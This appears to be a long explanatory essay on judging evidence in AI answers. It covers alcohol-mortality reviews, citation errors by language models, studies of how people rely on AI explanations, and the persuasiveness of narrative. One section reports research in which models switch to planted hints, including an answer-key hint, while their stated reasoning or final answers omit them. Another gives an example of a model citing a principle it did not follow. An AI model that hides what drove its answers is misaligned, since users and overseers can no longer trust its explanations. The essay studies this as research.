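The two reviews differ mainly in the deaths they counted. The National Academies counted deaths from every cause, which avoids errors on death certificates and captures effects of alcohol that nobody has identified yet. Counting all deaths also captures the effects of other differences between moderate drinkers and abstainers, such as income and diet, unless the researchers fully adjust for them.

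Shield, Keyes and colleagues (2025), in *Biases inherent in all-cause mortality studies*, found a sign that the adjustments were inadequate. In the study weighted most heavily in the National Academies' analysis, moderate drinkers were also 42% less likely to die of influenza and pneumonia. Alcohol is very unlikely to protect against either disease, so something else about moderate drinkers probably lowered their risk, and it may also explain some of their lower death rate from other causes.

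In their own study, Shield and colleagues counted only deaths from conditions that they judged alcohol to cause or prevent. They took a risk curve for each condition from earlier reviews and applied the curves to American death records. With this method, pneumonia patients' incomes don't affect the estimate for liver cirrhosis, but each curve still comes mostly from observational studies with the same weaknesses, and panels of experts had to choose which curve to use. Ned Calonge, who led the National Academies committee, similarly told The New York Times that models of this kind have potential biases of their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the story as *Health risks of alcohol accelerate after one drink a day, study finds* (2026).

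The reviews also differ in the amounts they covered. Five of the National Academies' eight studies looked at an average of about 0.7 drinks a day, so the pooled result is weak evidence about a man who has two. When the committee compared higher with lower amounts within the moderate range, it found a ratio of 0.96 (0.87 to 1.06), with low certainty. The draft estimates net lifetime deaths from alcohol per 1,000 people separately by amount. Its estimates are below, with 95% intervals. A negative number means alcohol prevents more deaths than it causes.

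| Drinks per week | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 (−47 to 11) | −15 (−34 to 6) |
| 3 | −11 (−41 to 16) | −11 (−30 to 11) |
| 7 | 2 (−29 to 29) | 0 (−19 to 22) |
| 14 | 39 (10 to 70) | 41 (18 to 63) |
| 21 | 69 (38 to 101) | 82 (58 to 108) |

The two reviews disagree much less than their summaries do. At one to three drinks a week, even the draft's best estimate is a small net benefit, though the intervals are wide and include net harm. At fourteen drinks a week the harm is clear, and the National Academies had little evidence about drinking at that level. The "1 in 1,000" threshold is the weakest of the draft's headline figures, because at seven drinks a week the interval for men runs from 29 deaths prevented to 29 caused.

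Age matters as well. Nearly all of the estimated benefit comes after 70, while for people between 15 and 39 the estimated harm is significant even at one drink a week. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old who ask the same question should therefore get somewhat different answers.

### What followed

The US dietary guidelines issued in January 2026 dropped the old daily limits on alcohol and simply advised adults to "consume less for better overall health" (KFF, *New Federal Guidelines for Alcohol Use*, 2026). The final version of the Alcohol Intake and Health Study came out in a journal that June. Keyes, one of its authors, said in a release from the Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health that "no protective effect of drinking was observed even at low levels". That wording is easy to misread if the final estimates resemble the draft's. The draft reported no *significant* net benefit,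 which is compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

Both reviews also drew accusations of bias. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some members of the National Academies panel had financial ties to the alcohol industry, and the industry called the other study ideologically driven. A good answer should mention the ties, but it should attribute the different results to the different methods, which readers can check, and treat motives only as a reason for extra care.

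*Health effects associated with alcohol consumption* (Dai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026), a larger review published in the same month, analysed 843 studies of 20 diseases and gave each link with alcohol up to five stars. It found higher risks of ten cancers. For heart disease, stroke, type 2 diabetes and dementia, the risk fell at low intake before levelling off or rising, but the review gave these links only one or two stars.

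Their stars differ from GRADE's levels because they combine the strength of the evidence with the size of the effect. The link between alcohol and breast cancer gets two stars partly because the increase in risk is modest, about 13% at 10 grams of alcohol a day, which is less than one American drink. But the estimate is fairly precise and draws on 68 studies, so an AI system that translated "two stars" into "weak evidence" would mislead a woman who is deciding whether to drink.

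Together, these sources support roughly the following answer. Having two drinks a day probably shortens life for both men and women. Nobody knows whether the net effect of a few drinks a week is slightly good, slightly bad or zero. Moderate drinkers die at a lower rate than people who never drink, but other differences between the groups explain some, and perhaps all, of that gap. Even light drinking raises the risk of some cancers, including breast cancer. Calonge, whose committee reached the more favourable conclusion, also believes that nobody should start drinking for their health.

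### Whether a citation supports its claim

Even a careful summary can be wrong if it attaches a number to the wrong claim. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the risk of "premature death" from alcohol was 1 in 1,000 at one drink a day and 1 in 25 at two. In the draft, "premature" means before the age of 70. The 1 in 25 figure roughly matches the draft's estimate of 39 deaths per 1,000 men who have two drinks a day, but that estimate covers deaths at any age. For premature deaths it is 24 per 1,000, or about 1 in 41. At one drink a day, the newspaper's figure is too low for women, since the draft estimates about 5 premature deaths per 1,000.

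The final paper may have revised these numbers, but its title, which Drug Policy Facts' *Alcohol Use In The United States* gives in full, also ties "1 in 25" to mortality in general. The newspaper named the right study and copied the right number, so a reader who confirmed that the study exists, or even searched it for "1 in 25", would find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the reader would have to compare the newspaper's whole sentence with the whole passage in the study.

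In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked the sources that seven language models gave for their answers to medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, which could read pages before citing them, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

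News answers had similar problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The two sets of figures measure different things, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The figures still show how often a citation could fail in 2025, when many people already relied on these products.

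When the retrieved sources disagree, the system also has to recognise what kind of disagreement it is. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separates cases where one source is outdated or wrong from cases where opinions or research findings really differ. If a page is outdated, the system should use the newer one, but if two competent reviews disagree, it should report both and explain why they differ. The models tested handled conflicts better when told to reason about them explicitly, though they still made many mistakes.

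An earlier experiment suggests why models have difficulty picking the better source. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models web pages that took opposite sides on contested questions. The models' answers depended heavily on how closely a page matched the wording of the question, and much less on features people tend to value, such as scientific references. On alcohol, a wine merchant's page titled "Is moderate drinking good for you?" might then outweigh a review chapter that never uses those words. Current models may do better, but they should still grade the evidence before deciding what it shows, so that a close match in wording carries no weight.

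### Whether readers look at the evidence

Citations let readers check an answer, but only if readers open them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when the evidence is one click away. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims from professional fact-checking websites such as Snopes and Full Fact. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could also click on boxes on the same screen to open two documents that the model had used.

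The researchers divided participants into three groups. One read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and percentage restated as a sentence. The model was wrong on half of the claims. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use its verdict or "do more research". In pilot sessions, when the researchers asked whether each claim was true, people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI.

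Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than the AI's explanation (52%), its verdict (41%), its certainty (31%) or their own knowledge (20%). Evidence came first in all three groups, but its lead over the explanation was not statistically significant among people who read about the model's uncertainty. Overall, participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

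The prose explanations did reduce how much people read. Participants without one opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Warren and colleagues say that people used evidence less often when they had an explanation, but reported use was similar across the groups, at 68% without an explanation, 71% with an explanation of the verdict and 65% with an explanation of uncertainty. People with an explanation seem to have settled for one document, or for the explanation's account of it, and still felt they had relied on the evidence.

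Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show that evidence improved anyone's decisions. Testing that would require a fourth group without documents. It is also unknown how well participants recovered from errors. Those who chose "do more research" then indicated whether they thought the AI was wrong or whether they needed more information, but the main results do not break down those replies.

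Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the same experiment as a chapter, so readers should count the results only once. An AI system that cited both publications as independent support would repeat the guideline panel's double count.

Participants still opened the documents unusually often. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies with links to outside pages, people clicked between 10% and 28% of the time, and only about 7% of the time for one set of health questions.

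Several things could explain the gap. Opening a box takes less effort than going to another website, and the participants knew that their task was to check facts. Warren and colleagues also hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat all of them as reasonably reliable, so that opinions about particular publishers would not affect the results. This may have increased reading, because nobody could see "National Academies" and move on. Participants complained about the missing names and tried to guess at quality from the format, the language and especially the presence of statistics, which a misleading source could easily include.

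A source's name can influence people who never open the source. In a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), which Warren and colleagues discuss, people followed fewer wrong answers and were more confident in their own answers when the AI listed its sources. But they opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. The experimenters had chosen the sources and made sure they were accurate, so trusting the list without checking it was justified, but readers of ordinary AI answers have no such guarantee.

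The share of citations that are sound determines whether they inform readers or merely reassure them. Suppose an answer cites sources for ten statements, but the sources fail to support three of them. If one reader in four opens a single link at random and reads the source carefully, 250 of every 1,000 readers will check a citation and 75 will find a fault. The other 925 will not, and many of them will trust the answer more because it has links.

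Readers are more likely to notice when a source doesn't match a claim if the system shows the supporting passage next to the claim, with the name and type of the source. A reader who saw "39 alcohol-attributable deaths per 1,000 people" beside a sentence about premature death could notice the mismatch. Most readers will not compare every sentence with its passage, so the system should also do this before it answers.

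## Explanations that readers can check

Even when every citation in an answer supports the sentence it is attached to, the reader still has to judge whether the evidence supports the answer's conclusion. AI systems usually try to help by explaining their reasoning. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right, faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer, and checkable if a reader can use it to test the answer without trusting the system. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

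### Plausible, faithful and checkable

Language models are good at sounding plausible. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this partly to training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical terms may convince a layperson to accept reasoning that a doctor can see is flawed.

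*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that was only plausible. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight on, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that the model followed the principle, and could not have used the principle to test whether going straight on was right.

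The complete list of a large statistical model's numerical weights is a faithful explanation of its answer, since those weights produced it. But as Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability*, nobody could use the list to verify the answer, and it would not sound convincing either.

Suppose a system guesses that a maze has a way through, and a separate program then draws a route. The route looks wrong because it heads away from the exit and doubles back, and the system didn't use it to make the guess. But a reader can still trace the route, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the system's answer is right.

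### Why many explanations do not help

Researchers hoped that explanations would show people when an AI system was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the studies that seemed to confirm this, the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow the AI more often therefore raised their scores, and the AI would have scored higher still on its own.

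Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

People working with the AI were more accurate on average than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when the AI gave only its confidence with its answer and 88% when it also explained the answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so on beer reviews and logic questions they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI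 was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes without help.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the LSAT data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that people mainly lost out by following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of the loss.

In an invented example, two readers each disagree with an AI on the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on six. The first reader adopts the AI's answer on exactly those six and gets all ten right. The second also adopts its answer on six questions, but the AI is right on only three of them, so this reader gets four of the ten right. Telling the second reader to trust the AI less would not fix this.

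### Fok and Weld's thesis

Fok and Weld, who both worked on Bansal's study, proposed a general reason for such results: explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They limited the claim to single decisions in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Explanations may still help developers find faults in a model, or help users learn over time how it tends to behave.

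They argue that a person and an AI together can do better than either alone only if the person accepts the AI's right answers more readily than its wrong ones. To do that, the person needs some information that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

An account of how an AI reached its answer rarely helps readers check whether the answer is right. An AI can give a credible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it might call a film review positive because the reviewer praises the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and readers who notice the bad reason may reject the answer. Sometimes the account does help, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, which gives a doctor good grounds for doubt.

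On this view, people need a way to verify an answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. A drawn route lets them check that a maze has a way through, and a sentence from a trusted source lets them check where Einstein was born. An incomplete explanation can still help, since a route that covers 90% of the way saves most of the work. An explanation can also be useful for verifying only one of the possible answers, because a complete route proves that the maze has a way through, but a route that runs into a wall does not prove that it has none.

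Checkable answers can make even a poor adviser useful. If the AI is right with frequency *p*, and a person recognises all its right answers and otherwise gets a share *h* right unaided, then

accuracy together = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%, yet together they reach 82%.

They reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

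The pattern is striking, but it comes from only five tasks, and Fok and Weld could already see the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. It is easy to call an explanation checkable after learning that it helped. The thesis would be more convincing if people who did not know the results had classified the explanations.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 participants, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. ChatGPT's explanations, based on Wikipedia passages, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

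People who read an explanation judged 74% of the claims correctly, about as many as people who read the Wikipedia passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. People with no help judged 59% correctly. Within these averages, accuracy differed greatly between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims that it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
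|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |

The contrastive explanation consisted of two texts by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. It protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes, but it also cost them some of its right answers. If these rates held for other systems, the two formats would do equally well when

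*p* × 0.87 + (1 − *p*) × 0.35 = *p* × 0.73 + (1 − *p*) × 0.56,

which gives *p* = 0.6. One-sided explanations would then be better with a system that was right more than 60% of the time, and contrastive ones with a less accurate system. Neither format did significantly better overall than the passages.

Some errors were easier to catch because the explanation contradicted itself. In one of Si's examples, the true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The explanation arguing against the claim objected that Neptune has 14 moons, which is more than 13. A reader could catch this without knowing any astronomy. Noticing contradictions of this kind was also the most common way that people who saw a one-sided explanation found the right answer when ChatGPT was wrong.

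The other claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins, with 2,326. The text in favour repeated that he ranks third, and the text against correctly put him fifth. Both texts were coherent, so a reader needed a ranking table to choose between them. With both texts, the reader could at least see which fact to look up.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The three experiments by Cohen and colleagues come closest to testing when prose explanations help. In the first, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight options filled the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered unaided, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either prose or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy at the three stages was 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8%, and confidence, on a scale of 1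 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The 48.8% combines prose and heatmaps, so it does not show how accurate students were with prose alone.

The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Error recovery was 16.2% for students who read prose and 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. Each group had only 80 chances to recover, so that is about 13 recoveries against 30. The test across all four AI groups gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

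Another weakness of that comparison is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the prose group's answers and explanations, while a specialised image model supplied the other group's answers and probabilities. The researchers also chose puzzles separately for each group, so that the AI would be right on six in ten. The gap in recovery could therefore come from the kinds of mistake the two models made or from the puzzles, as well as from the format.

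All four groups were less accurate than checkable answers would allow. The AI was right 60% of the time and students alone about 25%. If students did as well alone on the puzzles the AI missed as on the rest, Fok and Weld's formula gives a possible accuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.246, or about 70%. A simple rule of using the AI's answer whenever its top option led by more than ten percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise, would have raised accuracy in the probability group to 69.5%.

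The third experiment used LSAT questions with four options each. The AI was again right on six in ten questions, and each group again had 20 students. This time AI-written prose gave the best results.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prose by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prose by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
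| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The students with AI-written prose were statistically significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only students who did better than the AI alone. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

The reversal may be due to how easily students can check the explanations. An LSAT question contains everything needed for checking, so a student who is told that an answer option assumes something the passage never states can reread the passage to confirm it. Students can also check an explanation of a visual puzzle, for example by counting triangles, but they first have to translate each sentence back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations help more when they are in the same form as the problem.

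But too many other things changed between the experiments. A newer model, ChatGPT-5, wrote the LSAT explanations. The researchers had asked Claude to justify only its chosen answer to each puzzle, but they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option. A student who doubted the AI's choice on an LSAT question could therefore read about the alternatives, as could the people who read Si's contrastive explanations. Guessing was also more likely to succeed on the LSAT questions, which had four options instead of eight. A student who rejected a wrong answer from the AI and guessed among the rest would be right one time in three, compared with one in seven on the puzzles.

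The expert-written prose explanations came from Bansal's study, and Fok and Weld had classed them as not allowing verification. The better results with AI-written prose on similar questions suggest that checkability depends on what an explanation contains as well as on the task. Bansal's team wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same tone as those for the right ones, so an explanation for a wrong answer could easily sound as good as one for a right answer. A proper test would keep the model, the questions and the number of options fixed, and change only whether readers could check the explanation.

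### Whether models give their real reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. To test whether it is, researchers plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question once as it stands and once with a line such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they look for the professor in its reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the formal definition, which in words is

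score = switches to the hinted answer that the explanation credits to the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer.

If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the 40 explanations credit it, the score is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet credited the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and credited the hint in 70% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. The rate was lowest (36%) when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before, and highest (79%) when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

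The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, probably because his hints were more explicit and his standard for crediting them was looser. A second automated method, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave 83% overall instead of 70%. Models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches.

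The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

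Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but still faithful in what it includes, because a model combines many influences at once and a few sentences cannot list them all. In their tests, one small model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. More attempts barely helped the small models when the hints were in the formatting or hidden labels. These figures are rough because the automated judge missed more than two-thirds of the mentions that people found. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations matters less to readers than to researchers, because a reader usually sees only one answer.

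Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried part of the hint's influence on the answer, so the written text itself affected the answer. METR, which evaluates AI models, similarly suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* treating written reasoning more as a scratchpad that the model uses than as a story about its thinking.

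Mayne and colleagues used a different test, in which an explanation counts as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. Their measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

The models' explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observers' prediction errors, more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answers. For example, an observer whose accuracy rises from 80% to 85% makes 25% fewer errors. Between 5% and 15% of the models' explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. The observers were AI models, so people might benefit more or less.

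### Checking an argument from an unfaithful source

Suppose the system that found the double-counted trial looked for a mistake only because the user had complained about the panel. If its explanation doesn't mention the complaint, it leaves out a real cause of the answer. But if the two registration numbers match, the panel did count the trial twice, and a reader who has looked them up doesn't need to know why the system checked.

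Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend reading models' explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of the models' reasoning. They also write that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is too strong when the reader has checked an argument's premises and steps, but it is good advice for anything the reader must take on trust.

A claim such as "I found no other relevant trials" is hard to check without repeating the search. Selective evidence is a greater danger, because an argument can mislead even when every premise is true. If a user hints that moderate drinking is healthy, a system might describe three real studies that found a benefit and omit two that found none. The reader could check all three and find nothing wrong. One sound argument also doesn't show how the system will treat the next case, as the dilemma with the four men and four women illustrates.

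Readers can easily test an explanation by also asking the question in reverse. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models can argue coherently for "yes" to both a question and its reverse, even without a planted hint. When this happens, at least one of the arguments must be bad, however convincing both sound. Consistent answers prove less, because the same omission could affect both.

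### Computer-checked proofs

Formal proofs in mathematics are the extreme case of a checkable explanation. A human or AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result of the check doesn't depend on how elegant or plausible the proof looks, or on whether it faithfully reflects how the author found it.

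In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem. The theorem concerns finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. It states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it can be built up in steps from commutative groups. The original 1963 proof is about 250 pages long and very laborious to check by hand.

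Readers still have to trust that the checking program works correctly and that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, but leaves out the word "prime" in the formal version. The program will accept a one-line proof of the resulting trivial statement. To trust the Feit–Thompson proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal definitions of "finite group" and "solvable" match the usual ones. The program cannot confirm this, but doing so is much less work than checking the proof.

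Ordinary proofs can mislead readers in the same way. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* proves that its method earns a perfect score on the hint test, provided that the model is deterministic and a second model correctly identifies which explanations credit the hint. This proof covers only the score, and Zaman and Srivastava argue that the score measures something narrower than faithfulness. A reader might still mistake the result for proof that the explanations are faithful.

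### Disputes that turn on judgement

Fok and Weld cite four conditions, set out by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, for one member of a group to be able to convince the rest that an answer is right. The group must share a system of concepts and rules, and must have enough information to reach the answer. Members who could not solve the problem must be able to recognise a solution, and the member who solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to show them. Mazes and proofs can meet all four conditions, but people who disagree about a contested question often don't share a system of concepts and rules.

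Readers can check only part of the National Academies' rating of "moderate certainty" for its main finding on alcohol. They can confirm what kind of studies the committee used, but whether the rating for such studies should start at "high" or "low" is a judgement on which competent reviewers differ. Formal logic would not settle it, because a proof checker would accept the deduction from either starting point. Programs that compute a verdict from a graph of weighted arguments have the same limitation, because somebody has to choose the weights.

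It can be reasonable to follow an answer one cannot check. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance on an AI by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, rather than by whether its answer turned out to be right. On their view, someone who is right 60% of the time is reasonable to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare cases when the AI is wrong. This reasoning requires a track record, and nobody can compile one for the question of what certainty rating observational studies should start with. The system can instead give the final rating under each starting point, so that readers see how much of "moderate certainty" comes from the evidence and how much from the reviewers' choice of starting point.

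## Narrative explanations

Chatbots usually explain their conclusions in paragraphs, which researchers often call "narratives". In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, prose explanations helped people with law school questions but had no clear benefit on visual puzzles. Researchers use "narrative" to mean two different things, and separating them helps clarify when prose is useful.

### Two senses of "narrative"

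Persuasion researchers usually use "narrative" to mean a story about particular people or events, while AI researchers usually use it to mean an argument from evidence to a conclusion, written as continuous prose, whether or not it includes any people.

Suppose a town moves the start of its school day from 8 to 9 a.m., and the exam pass rate rises the next year. A story might follow Maya, a pupil who used to fall asleep in her first lesson and has now passed maths. A narrative explanation would report how much longer pupils slept, how sleep affects learning and what happened to the pass rate. Maya's story is easy to remember but describes only one pupil. A narrative explanation can draw on thousands of pupils, but its readers depend on the writer to include the right facts.

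### The story model of jurors

Psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied stories in the first sense. Jurors hear evidence witness by witness, often out of order. According to Pennington and Hastie's story model, jurors turn this evidence into a story by linking events through causes and intentions. The judge tells them what each possible verdict requires, and they choose the verdict that best fits their story.

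The model names three things that make jurors confident in a story:

- **Coverage:** the story accounts for most of the evidence.
- **Coherence:** the story is complete, does not contradict itself and fits what the juror knows about the world.
- **Uniqueness:** no other story explains the evidence as well.

For *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Pennington and Hastie had people watch a filmed murder trial and talk through their reasoning. Nearly half of the events the participants mentioned were inferences, often about goals or states of mind, that had never come up in testimony.

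In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), Pennington and Hastie tested whether making a story easier to build would change verdicts. Students heard a summary of a case in which a man had stabbed another after a quarrel and claimed self-defence. They all heard the same evidence, but the researchers arranged each side's evidence either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order witnesses had testified (witness order). The table gives the share of students who would have convicted the man of murder.

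| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Changing only the order of the evidence moved the conviction rate from 31% to 78%. When both sides used the same order, the rate was about 60% whichever order they used, so story order mattered mainly when only one side used it.

An AI answer could create the same imbalance without leaving anything out if it presents one position as a connected account and the objections as scattered caveats. Readers may then find the connected position stronger, even if both get the same number of words. This is an inference from a murder trial, where the dispute is about what happened on one night. A question such as whether moderate drinking shortens life concerns millions of people, and no single sequence of events can answer it.

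### Stories against statistics

On general questions, an explanation can use stories or statistics as evidence. Allen and Preiss (1997), in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis*, pooled 15 investigations and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation of about 0.10. That is roughly equivalent to persuading 55 readers in 100 instead of 45.

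Whether statistics or stories persuade people more depends on the outcome measured and on how emotionally involved people are. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs et al., 2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) found that statistics usually persuaded people more, but that stories could persuade them more when the topic engaged their emotions, as a severe threat to their health does.

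In *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) examined whether people who encounter a story move towards its message at all. They do, with correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, although only five studies measured behaviour. A story can therefore persuade people even if a good statistic would persuade them more.

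These analyses measured persuasion, which is useful only if the message is true. A parent's account of a child who received an autism diagnosis soon after a vaccination can be accurate and still lead readers to the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

*Memory and Comprehension of Narrative Versus Expository Texts* (Mar et al., 2021) combined more than 75 samples and found that people understood and remembered stories better than essays, by about half a standard deviation. But an AI system's prose explanation of why vaccines don't cause autism would count as an essay in that comparison, so designers who defend such explanations by citing the benefits of "narrative" are relying on evidence about stories.

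### Prose added to AI predictions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested narrative in the second sense. They recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and four judged whether people in US census data earned more than a certain income. For each person they judged, all participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time.

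For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other three also read an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. To get the extreme version, the researchers asked the model for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. Each participant made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

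The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Only the neutral ones raised reliance significantly above the level for predictions alone. The rise with persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and extreme persuasion seems to have put some people off.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues compared reliance on right and wrong predictions. Every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people became worse at telling them apart. People were also less likely to outperform the AI when they read persuasive (23%) or extremely persuasive prose (24%) than when they read neutral prose (31%) or no prose (30%), although these differences were not significant.

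More reliance on a system that is right 70% of the time would normally be expected to raise accuracy. If an explanation raises reliance by *x* on right predictions and by *y* on wrong ones, then on a yes-or-no question

change in accuracy = 0.7 × *x* − 0.3 × *y*.

Accuracy stays exactly the same only if *y* is about 2.3 times *x*. If both rise by five percentage points, accuracy rises by two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The results are therefore evidence against a large benefit from prose, but they don't rule out a small one.

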